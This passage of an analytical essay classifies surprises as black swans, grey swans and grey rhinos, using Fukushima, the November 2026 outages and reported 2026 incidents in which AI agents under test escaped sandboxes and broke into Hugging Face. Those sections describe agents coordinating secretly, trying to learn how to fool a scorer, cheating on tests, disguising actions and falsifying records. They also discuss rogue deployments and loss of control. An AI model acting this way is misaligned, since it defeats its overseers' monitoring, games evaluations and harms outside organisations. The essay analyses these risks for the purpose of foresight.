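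Doubting a high estimate also reduces the justified spending less than one might think. If an executive believes there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 100,000, the average is about 1 in 9,200. The precaution is then worth about 1.1 billion yen a year, eleven times what it would be worth if he used only the figure he thought more likely. Unlike courts, executives setting a budget don't have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, because even weak evidence of an enormous loss can justify a modest expense.

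The formula leaves out several things that mattered at Fukushima. It treats a loss of 20 trillion yen as no worse than a thousand losses of 20 billion, although only the single large one would bankrupt the company. It also omits the deaths during the evacuation and the loss of whole towns. Taleb would add that the probability of a very rare event is the number people are most likely to get wrong, which is a reason to spend more than the formula suggests. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. The law required TEPCO to arrange insurance or a deposit of only 120 billion yen for each site, less than 1 per cent of the damage the District Court counted. Executives who expected the state to cover most of the rest had a reason to use a much smaller *L*.

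The terms "black swan" and "grey rhino" don't specify a probability. An executive who calls a disaster a black swan afterwards implies that its chance had looked like zero, while a critic who calls it a grey rhino implies that it had looked close to certain. In June 2008, the estimates in Muto's papers were far from both zero and certainty.

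## Two surprises of 2026: AI agents' break-ins and the November outages

TEPCO had its most worrying figure for nearly three years before its regulators saw it. After two technological surprises in 2026, people again asked who had known what beforehand. In July, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company. In November, Microsoft, American air traffic control, the country's largest bank, Apple and a classified intelligence network had failures within six days.

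### What the agents did

An AI agent is a model that can use software tools and work through many steps on its own. In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it ran them with reduced safeguards in "sandboxes", closed environments meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. From July 8 agents got around both restrictions, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into part of OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored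 secrets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

At OpenAI's request, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, spent six days at its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. Their main aim in the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. In their recorded reasoning, they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.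 OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers focused on the week from July 7 and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had also disguised some of their actions. But the researchers took no payment, and their report agrees with OpenAI's on the main facts.

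### What was public beforehand

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published on February 3, had discussed AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the group thought this could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, but experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* also reports the finding that some models could tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. These warnings were dated and public, but they were too general for anything in the following six months to prove them wrong.

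That same month, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) approached the subject in *AI Loss of Control Risk* through "indications and warning", intelligence analysts' term for signs of a coming attack. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published their work, later titled an article about the break-in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

METR gave a more specific warning in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. In February and March it had examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start small ones, though not ones that would withstand serious countermeasures, and it expected this to change substantially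 "in the coming months". The events at OpenAI fit the description fairly well, although staff had started the agents themselves and were unaware only of what the agents were doing. OpenAI had taken part in the exercise, so it had reason to know of the danger.

Two other publications almost counted as warnings. On July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its role, Britain's AI Security Institute announced that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models in the break-in, tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

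The other was OpenAI's account of its earlier incidents, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20. Staff had told a model to post some results only on the company's internal chat system. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public website as well. In another case, it tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI paused the model's internal use, added new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access several weeks before the post. The post came a week after the break-in, so nobody outside the company could have used it to foresee the break-in. But it is good evidence of what OpenAI itself knew, because staff had seen a model leave its sandbox and had considered this serious enough to pause its use.

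### Class and instance

By the summer of 2026, the possibility that an agent under test might leave its sandbox to cheat was a white swan for any large AI developer. Some security specialists thought it had been one for years. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Snehal Antani, head of the security company Horizon3.ai, recalled a prototype that got out of a colleague's home network in 2019 and began scanning other systems. He accused the big laboratories of "fear-mongering". His story is plausible, but he told it in August 2026, when he had both hindsight and a commercial reason to find the break-in unsurprising.

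This particular break-in surprised even someone whose job was to study such dangers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, works at METR, which had published its warning in May. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things that she had got wrong when she began the investigation:

- She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, not hundreds working together.
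- She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for one another were probably garbled.
- She had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, when most wanted to learn how to fool the scorer.
- She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others.
- She had not expected them to make great efforts to falsify records of what they had done.

Cotra formed these expectations after OpenAI had announced that its models were responsible. If she could misjudge the event that badly even then, probably no one could have described it in June. Hindsight bias usually makes people overestimate how well they foresaw an event, so an expert's list of her own mistakes deserves some weight. METR's definition of a rogue deployment covered groups of agents, so a large, co-operating group attacking an outside company was a grey swan for METR, but close to a black swan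 for the general public.

Hugging Face described the intrusion as "different from anything we had handled before" (Bailey 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). The kind of attacker was new, but any company that stores other people's software can expect somebody to try a stolen password. A break-in of some kind was therefore a white swan for Hugging Face, even if this particular one was not.

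OpenAI did not need to foresee the details either. Antani and Evan Peña, who co-founded another security company, recommend treating an agent like an employee who may turn against the company, by limiting its permissions and recording everything it does. Those precautions work regardless of the number of agents. OpenAI has also concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Switching off the safeguards that block dangerous actions was reasonable, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because staff can watch an agent without stopping it.

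### What OpenAI had seen

OpenAI's technical report describes signals that came before the break-in. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and others soon left notes too. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using this message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents overloaded a shared internal service until it crashed, and the next day responders found that someone had taken control of it. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and a day later the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

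OpenAI admits that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That qualification is reasonable for May and June. Security teams see many alerts, and OpenAI has not published how many similar ones were harmless, so outsiders can't tell how much this one should have stood out. The leaders who handled the incident of July 5 did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. For them, it was one of Aven's unknown knowns, because another team at the company had seen it in May.

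By July 5, OpenAI could foresee a second escape without hindsight. Its responders had evidence that somebody had seized a shared service during the company's own tests, and a week earlier their colleagues had traced suspicious activity to the agents. A second escape was therefore a grey rhino for OpenAI, though only from July 5 to July 8. The company did respond to the danger, but too narrowly, repeating the mistake of the Maginot Line. Its responders repaired the particular weaknesses and restarted the tests, and the agents found other weaknesses.

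### When a repeated surprise stops being one

Other developers soon reported similar cases. Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations, going back to April, during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta also said that its models had broken into real systems during testing, and agents from the Chinese company Moonshot AI escaped containment. In his newsletter piece *Agents*, Girard counted five incidents by August 11, four of them during evaluations.

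The five disclosures in one summer suggest that the danger was never limited to OpenAI, but they do not show that escapes had suddenly become common. Anthropic's first cases were older than OpenAI's and became public only after the Hugging Face story drew wide attention. Nobody knows how many escapes remain undiscovered in old records.

A repeated event is no longer a surprise to observers who have learned of an earlier case and had time to act on it. By this rule, OpenAI could no longer claim surprise after early July. Other developers could still claim surprise at cases from the spring, unless they had seen earlier signs of their own, but not at cases in tests they began after July 21. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a further case, in which agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online during a test by the AI Security Institute.

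One earlier case is enough warning only if the same precaution would work against both it and the later one. A developer who has followed all the advice of 2026 may still be surprised if the next group of agents defeats the monitoring as well as the sandbox. Cotra wrote in August that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company, and she thought it plausible that one could lead to a much larger crisis.

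### Six days in November

The failures of November 12 to 17 had nothing obvious in common except their dates. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and UA.News (2026) list the explanations that each organisation gave:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | Email and other work services, for most of a day | A software bug from July, rerouted traffic and reduced server capacity |
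| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radio and radar links, so that it grounded flights nationwide | Work on a telecommunications line |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for some users | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Routine maintenance |

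United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott had shorter failures on November 16 and 17. Customers of several other banks also complained on November 16. Many of these complaints probably resulted from the trouble at Chase, which had slowed transfers through Zelle, a payment service that connects the banks. The complaints made it look as if much of the banking system was failing.

The FAA stopped departures at 3:54 p.m. Eastern time and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m. The agency counted 12,462 cancelled flights that day, not all of them because of the stop, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas* gives a total of more than 16,000, and some other press reports, which date the failure a day too early, give more than 18,000. The higher totals may include cancellations on later days. The FAA's number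 is the safest to use because the agency said which day it covered and what it included.

Officials took longer to agree on the cause. On November 17 Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said it was not yet clear. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports the preliminary findings that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on December 1. A technician working for the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a new router, a device that directs network traffic, in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21. He tried again on November 13 without knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault, and eventually forced the installation through. The router then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.

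L3Harris gave a different emphasis the day before the hearing. It and the router manufacturer's parent company each described the part of the failure for which they were not responsible. According to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent upgrade of the line had made worse. The parent company said of its devices, "They did not fail", and added that the one in question had worked as the installer had configured it, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*.

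### Four explanations

Duffy and Bedford blamed old equipment. The journalist Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, similarly points to decades of "technical debt", the repairs and replacements that organisations have put off. Old equipment was partly to blame in air traffic control, where older devices became unstable under the flood of messages, but a new router started the flood. Microsoft's bug was only four months old. Duffy also wanted $50 billion from Congress for modernisation. Some lawmakers objected to this at the December hearing, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

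Senator Mark Warner blamed the outages on hurried patching. He argued that AI can now find software weaknesses so quickly that companies and agencies have to patch many systems at once. Nicole Perlroth, who writes about cybersecurity, claimed in a post reproduced by NDTV that discoveries of serious weaknesses had tripled in a year. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ACS, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that organisations under this pressure were unlikely to be testing their patches enough. Warner's explanation is believable, but the affected organisations' own accounts give it little support. The FAA was replacing a line due to go out of service, and Microsoft did not mention a security patch. Apple's update and the NSA's maintenance could fit his explanation, since neither organisation gave details.

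The third explanation is that the failures happened close together by chance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that he had "no indication that these events are related", and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said much the same. ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages* quotes a post in which analysts at the research firm Forrester called the failures "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems". Whittaker adds that after one big failure, journalists and the public notice small ones they would otherwise have missed. Microsoft had a longer outage in September, but it got much less attention.

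Others suspected a hidden common cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times in *‘It’s not fine’* that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out. Marcus Rogers, a specialist in computer forensics at Purdue, asked how a company that did not know the cause of a failure could know that it was not a cyberattack. His question was a good one in the first few days and still applies to the NSA, but it has less force for the FAA and Microsoft, which have since described in some detail what went wrong.

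There had also been an online rumour that a worldwide cyberattack on November 17 would empty bank accounts and cut off the internet for three months. The rumour was detailed enough to check, and it turned out to be wrong.

### How improbable was the cluster?

Marlin's claim can be checked with a simple model. Suppose that major outages happen independently of one another and average two a week. The chance of exactly *k* in a given week then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events, and the chance of six or more is

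P(*N* ≥ 6) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.0166

or about 1.7 per cent. That sounds like good evidence against coincidence, but people would have been just as alarmed by such a week in March or August. The chance of at least one in a year of 52 weeks is

1 − (1 − 0.0166)^52 ≈ 0.58

On these assumptions, a week like this is more likely than not in any given year, even without a common cause. This is an underestimate because it counts only calendar weeks, and the November failures ran from a Thursday to a Tuesday. If any seven-day stretch counts, the yearly chance rises to roughly 90 per cent.

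The average of two a week is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Average outages per week | Six or more in a given week | At least one such week in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 2 | 1.7 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 3 | 8.4 per cent | 99 per cent |

There is no agreed count of the outages, partly because there is no agreed definition of a major one. Apple's, for example, drew reports from only a few thousand of its hundreds of millions of users. Lin spoke of six failures in a week, but adding United makes seven and leaving out Marriott makes five. If major outages average two a week, five or more will occur in about 5 per cent of weeks, three times as often as six or more.

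Marlin also seems to treat the improbability of a coincidence as the probability that something else was responsible. That probability also depends on how likely the alternative is. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden fault shared by half a dozen such organisations strikes in one week out of 1,000 and always causes at least six outages. Coincidence produces such a week about 17 times as often, so the odds are about 17 to 1 in favour of coincidence, even before considering the separate explanations.

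The calculation does not rule out Warner's explanation. If hurried patching raised the average from two outages a week to three, a week with six would be five times as likely, even if each outage had its own cause. Clayton said that the failures were unrelated and that they came from many organisations patching and upgrading old systems. Both can be true, because organisations can be under the same pressure without sharing a fault.

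### Warnings before November

There had been many warnings about air traffic control. In November 2009 a router problem disrupted the system without stopping flights nationwide, and the FAA adopted procedures for making changes safely. Bedford told Congress that he did not think those procedures had been effective. In January 2023 contractors accidentally deleted files from a database of safety notices, and the FAA grounded flights nationwide for about 90 minutes. The head of United Airlines called this a "wake-up call" about the agency's lack of resources (Schaper, 2023, *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says*). In September 2025 a telecommunications failure stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. The FAA blamed old infrastructure and L3Harris's failure to make sure that the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated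 infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The technician's failed attempt in October came just over three weeks before the November ground stop.

Duffy said in defence that L3Harris had done such work "thousands of times" without this trouble. But a long run of successes can precede a disaster, as it does for Taleb's turkey, which is fed every day until it is slaughtered. Past success is also less reassuring when a lot of work remains, and the FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers. If one conversion in 4,000 caused a failure on this scale, the chance of at least one during the programme would be 1 − (1 − 1/4,000)^3,600, or about 59 per cent.

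Some precautions would have been easy, such as doing the work at night. The FAA mostly did maintenance at night at major facilities, but at remote sites like El Dorado it usually worked during the day, and this job took place on a busy Friday afternoon. Bedford said he was surprised that a router "so far out in rural America" could have such a broad effect. The agency had apparently judged the risk by the site's size rather than by its connections.

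The case for hurried patching has a weaker record. Warner, Perlroth and Barlet all made it after the failures had begun, so their remarks do not show that anyone had foreseen the failures. Microsoft's September outage was a warning that its services could fail for a long time, but not a warning of this particular bug.

### Labels while the cause is in dispute

People can sometimes classify an event before they agree on its cause. Bedford, L3Harris and the router's manufacturer divide the blame differently, which will matter for contracts and repairs. But in all three accounts, a change at one site flooded a national network, and working at night, testing the line first and preventing one site from flooding the rest would have helped. The ground stop was therefore a white swan for the FAA, whichever account is right. It was also a grey rhino, because the agency had known of the weakness since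 2009 and its safeguards had not worked.

The same reasoning applies to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says training that rewarded cheating "may have contributed" to the agents' behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs were responsible and whether the planned remedies would work. Their findings could change how developers train models, but would not change whether OpenAI had reason to expect another escape in July.

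Microsoft's outage is harder to classify because it resulted from three overlapping conditions. Paté-Cornell calls this kind of combination a perfect storm, and outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's engineers had noticed any of the three conditions. After September, a long outage of some kind was a white swan, but this combination may have been a grey swan. The only public information about the NSA's outage is a statement about maintenance, so we can say little more than that networks often fail during maintenance.

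The cluster can't be classified as a whole yet, because it may not be a single event. If the failures coincided by chance, each should be classified separately, and the only thing left to explain is why people were surprised by so many failures in one week. If patching has made outages more frequent, further clusters are now a white swan for anyone who has followed the debate. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, said that people had to be prepared for more outages. Euronews' *US intelligence chief warns of more tech outages* (2026), published on November 23 after a failure at Delta Air Lines in Atlanta, reported that Clayton said the same.

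Neither of them said how many more outages there would be, and at two a week there would be plenty anyway. Once someone had defined a major outage, a count could show within months whether the average had risen. Over half a year, two a week comes to about 52 major outages and three a week to 78. If the true average were still two, chance would produce 78 or more in fewer than one half-year in a thousand.

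## Which category a sudden advanced-AI crisis would fall into

The break-ins and outages of 2026 did limited damage. Many people who build AI fear something much worse from more capable systems, and different commentators have called that danger a black swan, a grey swan or a grey rhino. They disagree partly because "AI crisis" covers too much. Someone who foresaw only "an AI crisis" would not know whether to repair software, stockpile vaccines or inspect laboratories, so it helps to divide AI crises into kinds that each suggest a precaution.

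### Five kinds of crisis

In a cascading cyberattack, AI systems would find weaknesses in software and break into one network after another faster than engineers could patch the software. Cascading cyberattacks are older than today's AI. In 2017 NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine, spread automatically to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage.

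If AI agents kept running outside their operators' computers, copied themselves and resisted removal, people would lose control of them for longer than they did in July 2026.

In an AI-assisted pandemic, somebody would use AI to design or produce a pathogen. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain that defenders would be at a disadvantage because, although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

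Chan and colleagues write mainly about an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research that the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. AI systems would do most of the work of building their successors, the successors would do it better still, and years of progress would take months or less. This might bring cures for diseases decades sooner. Chan and colleagues fear that it would also bring the other dangers sooner, leave people unable to check what the systems were doing, and give whoever controlled them more power than any rival could resist.

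The last kind is a danger nobody has named. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described many dangers in a January 2026 essay, but SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that he offered no defence against the "unknown unknowns".

| Crisis | Had people named the class beforehand? | Can anyone predict its timing and mechanism? | Do experts agree on its probability? | Do people neglect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
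| Cascading cyberattack | Yes | The mechanism largely, the timing no | On further large attacks, yes; on how much worse AI makes them, no | Partly |
| Loss of control over agents | Yes | The mechanism in outline, the timing no | No | Partly |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Yes | The mechanism in outline; the timing depends on someone's decision | No | Partly, like other pandemics |
| Runaway acceleration of AI research | Yes, since 1965 | Researchers have models of it but little data | No | Largely |
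| Something nobody has named | No | No | There is nothing to estimate | Nobody can neglect it |

The first four cannot be black swans for a government or an AI company today, though any of them might be a black swan for a member of the public who has never heard of it. Another large cyberattack is a white swan. The other three look like grey swans, since specialists know they are possible but can model them only roughly. There are serious arguments for other labels, however.

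### The argument for a black swan

Taleb (2007) gave the best argument for why the inventions that shape the future are the hardest part of it to foresee. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage, which is set in the Stone Age. A tribal forecaster who fails to predict the wheel will miss almost everything important, but if he can describe a wheel well enough to predict it, he already knows how to build one.

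Others have applied the black swan idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A breakthrough happens only once, so no one can calculate its probability from past frequency. Experts have also misjudged inventions in their own fields. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. About two years before he achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years away. The first AGI may have strengths and weaknesses so unlike a person's that people fail to recognise it. Detailed scenarios can also mislead people, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true.

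These are good reasons to distrust anyone who describes the coming crisis in detail, but they don't show that nobody could expect a crisis of this kind. Taleb's forecaster had never heard of a wheel, whereas several of the world's richest companies have announced that they are trying to automate AI research. Taleb's argument therefore applies best to kinds of crisis that nobody has named. With advanced AI, the surprises are more likely to concern the date, the design and the consequences.

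Taleb seems to have said little in public about AI as a catastrophe. In February 2026 he told the journalist Natalia Kniazhevich (2026) that he expected some software companies to go bankrupt, that newcomers often displace the pioneers of a technology, and that investors were underpricing the risk of a large fall in share prices. He was speaking at an event held by Universa, the crash-protection firm he advises.

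Wucker appears to have said equally little since she classed AI as an "unidentified" rhino in 2017. Her newsletter, *The Gray Rhino Wrangler*, covers obvious, probable dangers in general. In *We asked the world's leading experts and employers*, Monahan (2024) asked specialists to choose between black swan and grey rhino and concluded that a whole herd of grey rhinos was coming, but her question was about jobs.

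### The argument for a grey rhino

People who call the danger a grey rhino can point to a long series of public warnings. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In late 2025 the center reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

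In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter is stronger evidence than most petitions because the signatories can see what their employers' newest systems do, and many would lose money if development slowed.

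People who signed the same statement may have read it differently, though. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement, but in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* he wrote that he did not think AI could drive humanity extinct. He had understood the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to mean that the risk was "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

In September, Amodei (2026) gave a more specific warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

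His warning includes a date and a mechanism, which most warnings lack. But he wrote that a swarm *could* be capable of this, so a quiet year would not prove him wrong. He also has a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might help the leading company keep its lead. This is a good reason to want other evidence. The employees' letter provides some, because it came out before his essay and its signatories work for several competing companies.

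The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* gives less support than it seems to for classifying such a crisis as a grey rhino. More than 1,300 experts ranked 33 risks by severity, placing "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology writer, concluded from the report in South Africa's Sunday Times that nobody could say they had not been warned. But the category also includes harms such as biased decisions about jobs and loans. The survey shows that experts can see a danger, as Wucker's definition requires, but not that they think it highly probable.

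### Is a catastrophe highly probable?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Participants estimated how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 12 per cent among AI specialists and about 2 per cent among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent. The two groups argued for months and hardly changed each other's minds.

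Even the specialists' 12 per cent is not "highly probable". Spread evenly over 78 years, it is about 0.16 per cent a year, less than a tenth of the yearly chance that Marani and his colleagues gave to a pandemic about as serious as COVID-19. The forecasts are also four years old, and both groups may have underestimated how soon the danger would arrive. They had thought it unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did.

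*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which a company automates programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario has the dates and testable detail that a useful warning needs, and readers will soon be able to judge it. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, reporting that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that by the middle of 2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. They expect much more automation over the next few years and think the possibility of full automation in that time should be taken seriously.

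These forecasts concern different events. A catastrophe by way of runaway research requires AI to take over nearly all AI research, progress to run away as a result, and people to fail to control the outcome. Moderate disagreement about each step becomes enormous when the steps are multiplied, as three invented forecasters show:

| Step | Sceptical | Undecided | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research by 2030 | 30 per cent | 60 per cent | 90 per cent |
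| If so, progress runs away | 10 per cent | 40 per cent | 70 per cent |
| If so, a catastrophe follows | 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent |
| All three | 0.15 per cent | 4.8 per cent | 31.5 per cent |

The worried forecaster's estimate is 210 times the sceptic's, but it is still below one in three. A government with no reason to trust one forecaster over the others might average the three estimates, which gives about 12 per cent. That risk is much too large to ignore, though it is far from highly probable. Disagreement among experts does not by itself make a danger improbable, since some of them may be wrong. But a government would need a reason to believe the highest estimates before it could call the crisis a grey rhino in Wucker's sense.

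In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objects to treating the danger as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how people build and govern AI. On that view, one can call a catastrophe highly probable if nobody acts, which is probably what many people mean by a grey rhino. This use of the term is reasonable, but the claim is hard to check because, if people act and nothing happens, nobody will know whether they prevented a disaster or were never in danger.

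The answer also depends on which events count as a crisis. An AI-related incident that costs somebody a billion dollars in the next few years may well be highly probable, but a loss of control that kills a tenth of humanity is not highly probable on any of the estimates above.

### Is a danger that everyone discusses still neglected?

Few dangers have received so much publicity, but a well-publicized danger can still be neglected. Wucker told Jaye that grey rhinos are things people talk about without doing anything, so it's more useful to look at what governments and companies have done.

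AI companies and governments have taken some steps. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. OpenAI said it would do the same, according to the newsletter writer Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. But Trump refused to slow AI down, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called a proposal by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, an attempt to hold back China.

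Runaway research has had the least practical attention. Chan and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover the AI systems companies use for their own research or do not specify what companies must report. Research could therefore begin to accelerate inside a company without any government knowing.

Public attention to AI risk has also come and gone. More than 30,000 people signed a letter demanding a pause in AI development, and then the public moved on, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was now driving many political decisions. Six months later the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the subject returned to the front pages. The pattern resembles the "cycle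 of panic and neglect" that the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board saw in pandemic planning.

Executives who see the danger may still feel unable to stop. In February, Fortune (2026) reported computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that the head of each main AI company wanted to "disarm" but could not do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and its investors would dismiss its head. Axios (2026) called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

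The example may be too pessimistic. An executive who really believed that racing could kill everyone, including his family, would rank the outcomes differently. If slowing down together is worth 5 points and racing alone only 4, each company does best by slowing down as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The obstacle is then distrust, which outside evaluators could reduce by checking that both companies kept their promises.

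Governments and companies are neglecting the risk of runaway AI research, much as bankers kept quiet about Argentina's debt for fear of losing their jobs. The risk meets Wucker's condition that a grey rhino be neglected, but the evidence does not show that it is highly probable, which she also requires.

### Grey swans, and an essay about them

Cameron Shackell, who teaches at Queensland University of Technology, chose the label in between. In an essay of late 2025 that Stuff and interest.co.nz republished, he described three kinds of grey swan that could bring the AI boom to a sudden halt:

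- Security shocks, such as terrorists who use AI to design toxins, or a war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the advanced chips.
- Legal shocks, such as a ruling that AI companies must pay for the text and images they trained their models on.
- "One breakthrough too many", such as a free model that destroys the profits of today's leading companies, or an AI system that manipulates financial markets on its own.

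Several of these are crises for the AI industry that AI would not cause. Shackell also defines grey swans partly by people's failure to prepare for them, which brings his term close to Wucker's grey rhino. A grey swan in Taleb's sense can be a danger that people have prepared for well.

His label still suits most of the crises in the first table better than the alternatives do. Specialists can describe how agents might escape permanently, or how a criminal might use AI to make a pathogen, and can test parts of each process, but they cannot say how likely the whole sequence is. Shackell recommends building institutions that can withstand many kinds of shock, and adds that AI is changing faster than anyone can list its dangers.

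### Doubts that it will be sudden, or happen at all

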